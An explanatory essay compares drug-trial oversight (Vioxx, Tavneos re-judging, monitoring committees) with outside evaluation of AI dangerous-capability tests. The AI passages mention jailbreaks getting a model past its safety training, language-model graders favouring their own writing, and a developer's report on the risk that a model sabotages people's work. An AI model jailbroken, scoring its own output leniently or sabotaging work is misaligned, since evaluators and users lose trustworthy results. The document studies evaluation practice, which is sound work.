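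The transcripts correspond most closely to the case forms. A model may score 20% on a laboratory task because it lacked the knowledge, because it refused to answer, because a tool crashed or because the grader misread a correct answer. A reader needs the transcripts to tell these explanations apart.

Outsiders seldom see these records. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reviews public information on the access developers had given outside evaluators up to January 2026. Most evaluators could send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, but could not examine its internal workings. They often had only days to test it. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI gave METR, another evaluator,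 a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, rather than the results themselves.

Government institutes have sometimes had more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. That access helped the institutes attack the filters, but it did not amount to an audit of the companies' own capability tests.

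The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that requires. To clarify this, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each including everything in the one before.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Answers, raw reasoning, checkpoints, a version without safety training | Further training on the evaluator's data; probabilities behind each word | Full view of internal computations |
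| Settings | System prompt, tools and permissions | Sampling settings and non-public tool configurations | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Company's own tests | Assertions about what it ran and found | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest Level 1 for minor updates or low-risk models, Level 2 for significant jumps in ability, and Level 3 when a release decision depends on the result. They consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for today's companies. Even Level 1 would improve on the week that some evaluators have had.

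AI developers object to outside access for reasons similar to the drug companies'. An evaluator who can see word probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and design, and an evaluator given a version of the model that never refuses requests could misuse it. Transcripts of tests on biological weapons may themselves contain dangerous information, a problem with no close equivalent in a depression trial. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues propose temporary accounts, logs of what each evaluator opened, redaction, confidentiality agreements and, if necessary, a reading room on the company's premises.

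These precautions are reasonable for dangerous material, but too much is available only at the highest level. An evaluator at Level 2 would know how the company said it had tested the model, but couldn't check whether the company had scored a refusal or a software fault as a lack of ability. Reading a transcript also exposes much less of a company's technology than examining the model's internal computations, so there is little reason to restrict both to the same level. No level lists the scoring code separately, although an evaluator would need it to reproduce a score.

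An outside evaluator has one advantage over the Study 329 team, which could not treat the same adolescents again. If the developer keeps the tested checkpoint available, the evaluator can rerun the test with better prompts or more attempts. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to the same version, even after the developer has replaced it. But a new run can't show what happened in the developer's original run, including any attempts the developer left out of the system card. For that, the evaluator needs the original transcripts, in a form that several people can search, sort and mark up.

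## Why trials under-report harms

Case forms show only the harms that happened during a trial and that somebody wrote down. Many trials are too small, too short or too selective to detect a serious harm, even if the company running them is honest.

### Too few patients

Sponsors choose a trial's size so that it can detect the drug's benefit, and benefits are usually far more common than serious harms. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients who improve from 30% to 45%. About 160 patients in each group give the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Suppose the same drug also doubles the risk of a heart attack during the trial, from 0.5% to 1%. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is:

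n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The formula gives about 4,700 patients per group, nearly 30 times as many as detecting the benefit requires. A phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients in all, the top of the FDA's usual range, would have only about a 35% chance of detecting the doubled risk. If a million people then took the drug for as long as the trial lasted, it would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks.

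Sometimes no patient in the trial suffers the harm. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the risk is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A trial of 300 patients with no cases of liver failure is compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 100, and a trial of 3,000 with a risk as high as 1 in 1,000.

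### What Merck's early trials could detect

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding, so Merck designed Vioxx to block only COX-2. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001), in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, explained why this might endanger the heart. COX-2 also helps the body make a substance that keeps blood from clotting, while COX-1 helps make one that promotes clotting. A drug that blocks only COX-2 could therefore make clots more likely.

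A trial's power to detect a harm depends on how many cases can be expected, so following 10,000 fairly healthy people for a few months may reveal very little. Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, wrote to the *BMJ* that the company's FDA application for Vioxx covered about 60 trials and 10,000 patients, with no statistically significant sign of clots. He was responding to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), by Krumholz, Ross and colleagues. They replied that one FDA review had noted more clots on Vioxx than on placebo in six-week studies, though the reviewers considered the trials too small and too short to settle the matter. They added that Merck had not given patients an electrocardiogram at the end of the trials.

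Patients who later took arthritis drugs such as Vioxx were less healthy than those in the trials. In Western Australia in 2000, 68.8% of older patients prescribed arthritis drugs were also prescribed cardiovascular drugs, according to *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*. The Vioxx trials had largely excluded such patients.

Trials also record harms less systematically than benefits. Staff measure the primary outcome on a fixed schedule, but often learn of side effects only when a patient mentions them. The company then sorts the descriptions under headings, as GSK did when it filed suicidal behaviour under "emotional lability" in Study 329. Even honest sorting can hide a pattern, because when related events are split among several headings, each heading may have too few to reach statistical significance.

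### Three missing heart attacks

Merck's largest test of Vioxx was the VIGOR trial, reported in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000). It assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to take either naproxen or twice the highest dose of Vioxx approved for long-term use, and followed them for a median of nine months. The trial was a clear success for Merck on its primary outcome, serious upper digestive problems such as ulcers and bleeding, which occurred in 56 patients on Vioxx and 121 on naproxen.

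The trial's design included no separate analysis of heart attacks. Bombardier and colleagues reported them as a point in naproxen's favour, writing that they were less common on naproxen (0.1%) than on Vioxx (0.4%), a relative risk of 0.2. Readers had to invert this ratio to see how much higher the risk was on Vioxx. Bombardier and colleagues added that the difference was significant only among the 4% of patients whose medical history meant that they should have been taking aspirin.

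The percentages left out three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), a notice from the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gave the figures with and without those heart attacks.

| | Without the three | With the three |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks on Vioxx | 17 | 20 |
| Heart attacks on naproxen | 4 | 4 |
| Relative risk, all patients (95% interval) | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
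| Relative risk, patients who did not need aspirin | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

Omitting the three cases helped support the reassuring claim that most patients had nothing to worry about, although the overall excess was still more than fourfold without them. That claim would have been unsound even if the published count had been complete, because among patients who did not need aspirin, the interval without the three cases includes both no difference and a tenfold increase.

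### Two cut-off dates

The three heart attacks were missing because Merck counted heart attacks only up to 10 February 2000 but counted stomach events until the trial ended about a month later. The last month could therefore add to the drug's apparent benefit but not to its apparent harm.

The earlier date came from an exchange between Merck and the trial's data monitoring committee, the outside experts who see a running trial's unblinded results and can recommend stopping it. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a post on the blog Health Care Renewal, quotes an investigation by the broadcaster NPR. In December 1999 the committee decided that the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the trial, but asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. Merck wanted to wait. When the committee's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted, Merck proposed an analysis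 with the earlier cut-off, and Weinblatt agreed.

Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair. Soon after accepting the cut-off, while some patients were still taking the study drugs, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. A Merck employee also attended all the committee's meetings, including its private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. Weinblatt replied that he had used independent medical judgement throughout, and that the committee had finished its task before he joined Merck's advisory board. A lawyer for Merck said that the employee's presence had not stifled discussion. None of this proves that money affected the decision, but it gives patients reason to doubt a judgement that was meant to be independent.

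### Was naproxen protecting the heart?

The committee told NPR that it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks, naproxen was preventing them, or both. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its data could not distinguish between these explanations. Naproxen could plausibly have prevented heart attacks, because it blocks COX-1 and so makes blood less likely to clot. In laboratory tests that Mukherjee and colleagues cite, naproxen stopped platelets from clumping about as well as low-dose aspirin did (93% against 92%).

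But naproxen would have needed a very large effect to explain the result. If Vioxx was harmless, a relative risk of 5 means naproxen prevented four of every five heart attacks. Even the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.68, means it prevented two in five. Curt Furberg, one of the experts NPR consulted, said there was no good evidence that naproxen protected the heart at all.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so Mukherjee and colleagues compared its Vioxx patients with the placebo patients in four earlier trials of aspirin. The heart attack rate was 0.74% a year among the Vioxx patients and 0.52% among the placebo patients. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison was shaky, because VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of a heart attack. They called for trials designed to measure the danger.

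Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) pooled the trials of rofecoxib (Vioxx) in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. There were 52 heart attacks on Vioxx and 12 in the control groups, according to *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors. The pooled data showed no significant protective effect from naproxen.

### The placebo trial that ended Vioxx

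The deciding evidence came from APPROVe, a trial testing whether Vioxx could prevent new bowel polyps. It compared a standard daily dose with placebo, not naproxen, in 2,586 people over three years. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported confirmed clots, including heart attacks and strokes, in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo. The relative risk was 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The safety board and steering committee recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004.

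Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months, which would have reassured people who had taken the drug briefly. Their analysis was unplanned and split the events into two periods, leaving few in each. They also counted an event only if it happened during treatment or within 14 days of the last dose, so a heart attack a month after quitting did not count. More patients had quit Vioxx than placebo, including 25 who quit Vioxx because of high blood pressure, compared with 7 on placebo. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, the trial's final analysis, included follow-up after treatment. It found 59 cardiovascular events or deaths on Vioxx and 34 on placebo, and the data were compatible with a risk that began early.

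More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx (rofecoxib). *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* multiplies that number by APPROVe's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients to estimate a possible 1.3 million additional heart attacks, strokes and similar events. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that every user took the drug for as long as the trial's patients, who averaged more than two years.

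### Merck's defence

Merck said that the three heart attacks happened after a "pre-specified cut-off date", according to CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal. Mayer adds that the company presented the later data at a public FDA meeting in February 2001. He says the *New England Journal*'s editors knew of the data that year but did not express concern until late 2005, when lawyers wanted their testimony. He also points out that all four critics writing in the *BMJ* had worked for people suing Merck, and says that one was due about $300,000 for himself and his assistants.

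Merck's board hired John Martin, a former federal judge, to investigate. His 1,700-page report cost $21 million and concluded that "management acted with integrity", as Insurance Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006) reports. A securities lawyer not involved in the litigation told the *Los Angeles Times* that nobody should be surprised by such a conclusion from a company's own counsel. By January 2007 Merck had won more than two-thirds of the jury verdicts.

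The public disclosure in 2001 counts in Merck's favour, and the editors could have acted much sooner. But an internal memo shows that at least two of the article's authors knew about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication, in time to add them. Curfman and colleagues found that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before Merck's team submitted it. The cut-off was "pre-specified" only in a weak sense, since Merck proposed it after the monitoring committee had raised the heart problems.

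### What journals leave out

Other trials show a similar gap between what sponsors record and what they publish. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 evaluations that compared journals with sources such as company reports and registries. Where a study had both a published and an unpublished version, a median of 46% of the published versions contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. In the 11 evaluations that counted individual adverse events, a reader who relied on journals alone would have missed a median of 64% of them, with a range of 43% to 100%.

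However, adding the unpublished data made no marked difference to the direction or significance of the risk in most of the 20 pooled analyses, though it narrowed the confidence interval in 15. Missing data on harms seems to leave doctors uncertain more often than it misleads them. Golder and colleagues also warn that their own figures may be too high, because researchers may be more likely to publish a comparison when it finds a large gap.

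Registries report harms more completely than journal articles do, partly because they provide a field for each number. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared registry entries and articles for 202 trials. The entries gave all serious adverse events for each group in 99% of trials, and the articles in 63%. Some articles listed only the adverse events that differed significantly between groups, a practice especially likely to leave out rare harms.

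A sponsor can also choose which months of a trial's results to publish. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a trial of celecoxib, a rival to Vioxx, whose published article reported fewer ulcers with celecoxib after six months. The authors already had the twelve-month results, which showed no advantage.

Medical editors have tried to fix this with the CONSORT guideline. The 2001 version had a single item on harms, and a separate extension followed in 2004, according to *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*. CONSORT Harms 2022 incorporates harms into the main checklist. Under it, investigators should define in advance which harms they will look for, and how and when. They should also explain how they selected any unplanned harms for the article, report who was blinded, and include harms in the abstract.

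Few trials meet this standard so far. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* examined 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery and found that 14 adequately defined their outcomes for both benefits and harms. *Side-effects of MDMA-assisted psychotherapy* found that eight trials of the drug MDMA met between 21% and 64% of the applicable checklist items. Seven of the eight appeared before 2022, so their investigators could not have followed the new checklist, but they could have used the 2004 extension.

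### Reading a null result in an AI test

The same arithmetic applies to dangerous capability evaluations. If a model fails all 30 attempts at a hacking task, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on its true success rate at about 10%. A model that succeeds 10% of the time is useful to a patient attacker, because 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row to bring the limit down to 1%.

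The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the task represents the real danger. It also matters whether an attacker can tell which attempt worked, which is easy for a software exploit and hard for a laboratory protocol. Evaluators have less excuse for small samples than drug companies, because running a model another 270 times harms nobody and is often cheap.

Uplift studies have human participants, so they are harder to enlarge. The laboratory study that CSIS described, which found no significant effect, had 153 participants. Assuming equal groups and a 5% success rate without a model, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if access to a model raised that rate to nearly 20%, so it could easily have missed a doubling to 10%.

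Anthropic's evidence that its November 2026 model fell short of CB-2 has a similar weakness. No report in the test scored well for feasibility, but if there were ten reports, that result would be compatible with a true rate of feasible reports as high as 26%, and if there were thirty, about 10%. The test was also limited to 16 hours, whereas real attackers could work for months. The graders' estimate of how long the work would have taken without the model had nearly doubled since an earlier estimate. That rise deserves attention, as rising blood pressure in patients taking Vioxx did, but it doesn't show that the model crossed the threshold.

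Weak elicitation can hide what a model is able to do, just as too low a dose can hide a drug's harms. Two smaller trials of Vioxx used a quarter of VIGOR's dose and recorded only 12 cardiovascular events between them, too few for a meaningful comparison. If an evaluator gives a model poor instructions, no tools and a single try, a low score shows little about what an attacker might get it to do with better methods.

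### Before and after safeguards

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and add filters that block some of the rest, so a test of the finished product measures ability and willingness together. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish results from both before and after these safeguards are added. The earlier results show what someone could do after stealing the model or tricking it into ignoring its training (a jailbreak), while the later ones show how well the safeguards work for users with ordinary access.

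Bowen and colleagues illustrated how refusals can hide knowledge by testing four models of the time on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions test dangerous knowledge but look harmless enough that the models almost never refused them. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75% correctly. The researchers then rewrote the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and o1 with 10 to 15%. Someone who saw only the second test might have concluded that o1 knew much less than GPT-4o. The compliance rates are rough because they are based on only 39 questions, and multiple-choice answers are a poor guide to practical skill.

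Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025 and found that OpenAI had published results for o1 both with safeguards on and with refusals reduced. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards on, and Anthropic had tested Claude 3 and 3.5 only with refusals reduced. Meta's only sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1. Meta did not say whether the tested version had safeguards.

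One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If the unguarded model can't do anything dangerous, its refusals hardly matter, and if the safeguards are reliable, its hidden abilities may not matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that the next model may be more capable, so developers should find out whether their safeguards work before depending on them. They also accept that an unguarded version would be worth stealing, and recommend strict limits on who can use it.

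Both results are lower bounds on the danger, because a better prompt might reveal more ability and a new jailbreak might defeat the safeguards. The "unguarded" result can also be misleading because the model may still refuse requests. Meta said it ran some cybersecurity tests without guardrails, yet the models kept refusing requests. Anthropic did not specify how often its "low-refusal" versions still refused. A developer that reports a low score should therefore report how many failures were refusals.

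## Independent monitoring committees and blinded judging of outcomes

A sponsor can pay for a trial without making every important judgement in it. A data monitoring committee can watch the results while the trial runs, and blinded adjudicators can decide what happened to each patient. Both arrangements depend on details that rarely appear in a journal article, such as who chooses the cases and who may see the data.

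### What a monitoring committee sees

Somebody has to look at the results of a long trial before it ends, because the drug may be killing patients, or may work so well that it would be wrong to keep giving others a placebo. A sponsor that saw the results might change the trial to suit them, so a committee of outsiders looks instead. The FDA described how these committees should work in guidance from 2006, and published a draft revision in 2024. US rules require a committee only for some emergency research on patients who can't give consent, but the FDA recommends one for large trials that measure deaths or other serious outcomes.

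The sponsor usually picks the members of the monitoring committee, sometimes through a steering committee of senior investigators. Three members may be enough, including doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician who understands interim results. Members shouldn't work for the sponsor, treat patients in the trial or have a financial stake in the outcome. A charter sets out when the monitoring committee meets, what it receives, who may attend, how it handles conflicts of interest and what might lead it to recommend stopping the trial.

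A separate statistician, ideally from outside the company, holds the treatment codes and prepares two reports. The open report covers recruitment, dropouts and missing data for all patients combined, and the sponsor may read it. The closed report compares the treatment groups. Only committee members and that statistician should attend the session on the closed report, and the sponsor should not get the minutes until the trial is over.

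The committee then recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor decides whether to follow the advice. The FDA expects to hear about recommendations that concern safety, and it can halt a trial itself. Ethics boards can also withdraw their approval.

Practice has sometimes been much looser than this. Peter Gøtzsche's group in Copenhagen examined 44 protocols for industry trials from 1994 and 1995. In 16, the sponsor had access to the accumulating data, and only one of the matching journal articles disclosed this. Another 16 let the sponsor stop the trial at any time for any reason. These trials predate the FDA's guidance, so they show what companies did without it.

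### How many looks a trial can afford

Each time a committee looks at the data, it may find a significant result by chance. If a drug does nothing, and the committee looks five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. The chance of at least one false positive in five separate trials would be 23%, but looks at the same trial share much of their data, so their errors overlap.

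Statisticians deal with this by treating the 5% as a budget. A spending function sets how much of the budget the committee may have used at each stage. A common choice, named after the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, is:

α(t) = 2(1 − Φ(1.96/√t))

Here t is the fraction of the planned information collected so far, such as the share of expected deaths, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal (bell-shaped) variable falls below x. Halfway through, t is 0.5, so 1.96/√0.5 is 2.77 and the formula gives about 0.6%.

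| Share of information collected | Total false positive risk allowed so far |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% |
| 40% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 5% |

With a single interim look at the halfway point, stopping early would require a p-value below about 0.006, and the final analysis would require one below about 0.048. The early test is very strict, but it leaves the final threshold close to the usual 0.05. The committee can also add or move a look without exceeding the trial's overall false-positive limit, provided it doesn't choose the timing because of the results it has seen.

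Committees usually ask for less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. They may also stop a trial for futility, when it is unlikely to succeed even if it continues. These rules guide the committee's judgement but don't replace it, since a small excess of deaths might matter more than a significant improvement in symptoms. Stopping early for benefit tends to exaggerate the benefit, as does publishing only significant trials.

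### Judging outcomes without knowing the treatment

A monitoring committee relies on others to decide whether a patient with chest pain had a heart attack or whether a disease has gone into remission. In many trials, an adjudication committee makes these decisions from each patient's file, with any sign of the treatment removed.

The value of blinded judging depends on how much judgement the outcome requires and whether the doctors treating the patients know which treatment each patient received. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson's group compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same 21 trials and reported that the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. But a 2016 Cochrane review of 47 trials found that central committees and local doctors gave the same estimate of the effect, on average. Many of those doctors were blinded,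 so the committees had less bias to remove.

### Nine patients in the Tavneos trial

Tavneos (avacopan) treats severe ANCA-associated vasculitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels. Its developer, ChemoCentryx, tested it on 331 patients in a trial called ADVOCATE. Half took avacopan and half took a tapering course of the steroid prednisone, and everyone also received standard drugs that suppress the immune system.

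The trial had two primary outcomes, remission at week 26 and sustained remission at week 52. To be in remission, a patient had to score zero on a checklist of signs of active disease and have taken no steroids for vasculitis in the previous four weeks. Steroids for an allergic reaction didn't count against the patient, so ChemoCentryx had a blinded committee judge why each patient had taken them. In 2016 the FDA had told the company that it would not consider approval unless avacopan beat prednisone at week 52.

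The following sequence comes from the FDA drug centre's proposal to withdraw the drug's approval, published in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal.

| November 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5th | Medpace, the contract research organisation, finishes its checks; the database is locked and unblinded |
| 8th | ChemoCentryx's chief medical officer receives the first analysis, which misses superiority at week 52 (p = 0.1025) |
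| 12th | Medpace rechecks the recorded verdicts and finds no errors; a consultant statistician confirms the analysis; the company's biostatistics director searches the unblinded data for verdicts to question |
| 13th | The two executives settle on nine patients; the consultant reruns the analysis with the verdicts they expect and gets a significant result |
| 14th | The committee's chair, David Jayne, receives the nine files |
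| 20th | Second database lock; the new analysis succeeds (p = 0.0132) |

On the 9th, the chief medical officer had written, "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here." Six of the nine patients had taken avacopan, and Jayne, who was still blinded, reclassified five of those six as being in sustained remission. The three prednisone patients could not have changed the week 52 result, because two had left the trial too early and the third had taken too much steroid.

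Blinding Jayne did not remove the bias, because people who knew the treatments had chosen his cases. Suppose a committee makes ten mistakes, five against each drug. If the company sends back only the five against its own drug, a blinded and perfectly accurate judge will correct all five, and the trial will be more biased than before. The executives mainly searched patients with a score of zero whom the committee had judged not to be in remission, so they could not find patients whom the committee had wrongly counted as successes. The files also came with a table pointing Jayne to the facts that might change each verdict.

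For one of the five patients, the change is hard to explain as a routine correction. At a blinded meeting in October, the chief medical officer had said that this patient's response couldn't be assessed at week 26 and that the patient therefore counted as a failure. After unblinding, he argued that the committee had misapplied the rule on missing data.

ChemoCentryx gave the FDA only the second analysis. When reviewers asked in December 2020 about the dates of unblinding, the company mentioned only the lock on 20 November. The FDA approved the drug in October 2021 despite doubts among its primary reviewers. The officials who recommended approval relied partly on the week 52 result. The facts emerged because shareholders had sued ChemoCentryx for securities fraud. An expert witness for the shareholders described the re-judging in a report filed in May 2025, and the FDA then demanded the records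 from Amgen, which had bought the company in 2022.

### Amgen's reply and the Duke review

In a filing of 23 July 2026, Amgen (2026) does not dispute that staff with access to unblinded data chose the nine patients, but argues that they were correcting mistakes. For example, six of the patients had records showing that they took steroids for something other than vasculitis, and one verdict contained a transcription error. Amgen adds that nobody altered the underlying medical data, and that the committee's charter let the sponsor question verdicts and allowed re-judging.

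The FDA, however, says that the same charter allowed re-judging only when a hospital had changed a patient's data, and that it barred changes after the database was locked. The FDA concedes that one clause it relies on mentions only the disease scores, but argues that the clause also covers remission because every remission verdict depends on those scores.

The missing disclosure matters more than the dispute over the charter. If the corrections were legitimate, the company could have reported both analyses and let the FDA judge. Its clinical study report did disclose small corrections made to a different score after the lock, and included the original and revised tables. Amgen calls the omission "unfortunate" and says it would have acted differently, but maintains that no regulation required the disclosure and that the application contained no untrue statement.

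Amgen also hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute to judge the primary outcomes of the whole trial again, blind. MedPage Today's *New Avacopan Analysis Sent to FDA* (2026) gives the results as Amgen reported them. At week 26, 68.1% of avacopan patients and 67.1% of prednisone patients were in remission. At week 52, 61.4% and 52.4% were in sustained remission. Avacopan was non-inferior at both times, meaning it was not worse than prednisone by more than a set margin, but the new analysis no longer showed it to be superior at week 52.

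ChemoCentryx had reported a difference of 12.5 percentage points at week 52. Five verdicts in a group of about 166 patients account for 3 of those points, so the undisclosed analysis must have shown a difference of roughly 9.5. Duke's figures, from judges who reviewed every patient, give a difference of 9.0, which is close to the result the company left out.

The FDA had said in April, before Duke finished, that no further re-judging could rescue the trial, because each new analysis is another opportunity for a favorable result by chance. Amgen's statistical expert answers that a single, complete and blinded review differs from repeated testing. He has a point, since Duke did not pick its cases and its verdicts weakened the company's claim. But the FDA told ChemoCentryx in 2016 that non-inferiority would not be enough. Amgen argues that matching prednisone is still valuable because patients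 on avacopan took 56% less steroid on average.

### What the journal and the regulators did

The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the trial's article on 29 June 2026 at the request of Jayne and another academic author, Peter Merkel. According to Rheum Live's *Avacopan* (2026), the retraction notice states that the academic authors did not know the re-judging had taken place after unblinding.

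European regulators acted faster than the FDA. The EMA's medicines committee concluded on 25 June that the trial had breached good clinical practice and that the data it had received were "incorrect and misleading". It recommended revoking the drug's authorisation, and the European Commission issued a binding decision on 4 August (EMA, *Tavneos*, 2026). Britain's regulator, the MHRA (2026), stopped supply to new patients on 1 September and intends to revoke its authorisation on 1 March 2027, after existing patients have had six months to switch.

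In January 2026, the US FDA's drug centre asked Amgen to withdraw Tavneos, and in April it formally proposed withdrawal. Amgen has requested a hearing. The FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS* (2026) explains that the agency's commissioner decides whether to hold one and whether to withdraw the drug, which stays on sale in the meantime. US regulators were still weighing the decision on 31 August, according to Wexler's *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy*.

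The delay creates risks both for patients who stop taking avacopan and for those who stay on it. About 3,500 Americans were taking the drug in February, and their other options often have serious side effects. The FDA has linked avacopan to 76 cases of liver injury, eight of them fatal, and a safety study the agency required at approval had enrolled only 21 of a planned 300 patients.

### RECORD: a re-judging that upheld the result

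Amgen points out that the FDA has relied on re-judged trials before. It did so with rosiglitazone, the diabetes drug that Nissen and Wolski had linked to heart attacks. GSK's long-term trial, RECORD, compared rosiglitazone with older diabetes drugs in 4,447 patients and found no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions. But the trial was open-label, meaning that doctors and patients knew which drugs each patient was taking. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, went through case forms and reported that the trial's staff had handled doubtful cases in ways that favoured the drug.

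The FDA ordered GSK to commission an independent review, which the same Duke institute carried out. Its staff re-examined every death and searched the records for heart attacks and strokes that the original team might have missed. Blinded judges then classified the cases. The institute reported in 2013 that the combined rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke on rosiglitazone was 0.95 times the rate on the older drugs (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.17). The original figure was 0.93 (0.74 to 1.15). The FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug that year.

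The review rebutted the charge that biased classification had produced the result. It could not remove other biases from the open-label design, because knowing a patient's treatment may also affect whether a doctor sends the patient to hospital or which symptoms the doctor records. The review also did not settle whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks. The ratio for heart attacks alone was 1.13, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.59, which includes an increase as large as the one Nissen and Wolski had reported.

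### How independent are the outsiders?

In all these cases the sponsor chose or paid the outsiders, which gives them some reason to stay on good terms with the company. Some, like the chair of the Vioxx committee, have other financial ties to it. Jayne was not a ChemoCentryx employee, but he chaired the adjudicators and was also first author of the article, so he had a professional interest in the trial's success. Nothing in the FDA's account suggests that he knew what the executives were doing.

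However, a review can go against the company that pays for it. Amgen paid for a review at Duke, and its drug lost the claim of superiority as a result. How much of the trial the judges review seems to matter at least as much as the fee. Duke's judges reviewed the whole trial both times, while Jayne saw only the nine files that the company sent him.

Outside monitors are also more useful if they can report to somebody other than the sponsor. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring board, which the US National Institutes of Health had convened, told both the government and the company that the figure might be based on outdated data. Government officials made the concern public within a day, and AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76% that week. A board that reported only to the company could not have forced this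 small correction so quickly.

### Blind graders in AI tests

AI evaluators can often blind a grader by removing the label from an answer. OpenAI did this in GDPval, a 2025 test of professional work in which experts compared unlabelled work by AI models and by people in the same occupation. OpenAI reported that a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, performed best, matching or beating the human in just under half of the comparisons.

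Blinding is especially important in an uplift study because a grader who expects the model to help may score its users generously. A 2026 laboratory study of 153 novices kept its investigators blind to which participants had a model. About 5% of the novices with a model completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those with only the internet. Because the investigators were blinded, their expectations about AI are unlikely to explain the null result.

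AI models are common as graders in large evaluations, and removing the label may not be enough to blind them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models could recognise their own writing and tended to score it higher. Human graders may also recognise a model's style. In the bacteriophage test of Anthropic's November 2026 model, mixing in unlabelled reports from teams using an older model would have shown how much the graders' expectations affected their time estimates.

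The Tavneos case also suggests a rule for checking grades. A developer that gets a worrying score has good reason to read the transcripts, and may find that some successes were flukes or that the grader was too lenient. If it doesn't read the transcripts of failed attempts as carefully, its corrections will all lower the score, even if each one is right. In a fair check, someone who doesn't know the total score or the threshold would review a random sample of successes and failures.

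### Outside review of a developer's risk report

The closest AI counterpart to a monitoring committee is an outside group that reviews a developer's own safety case. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work of its own accord, and judged the risk to be very low. METR reviewed the report and published its opinion, agreeing with the overall conclusion but disputing parts of the argument. METR also reviewed the equivalent report for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

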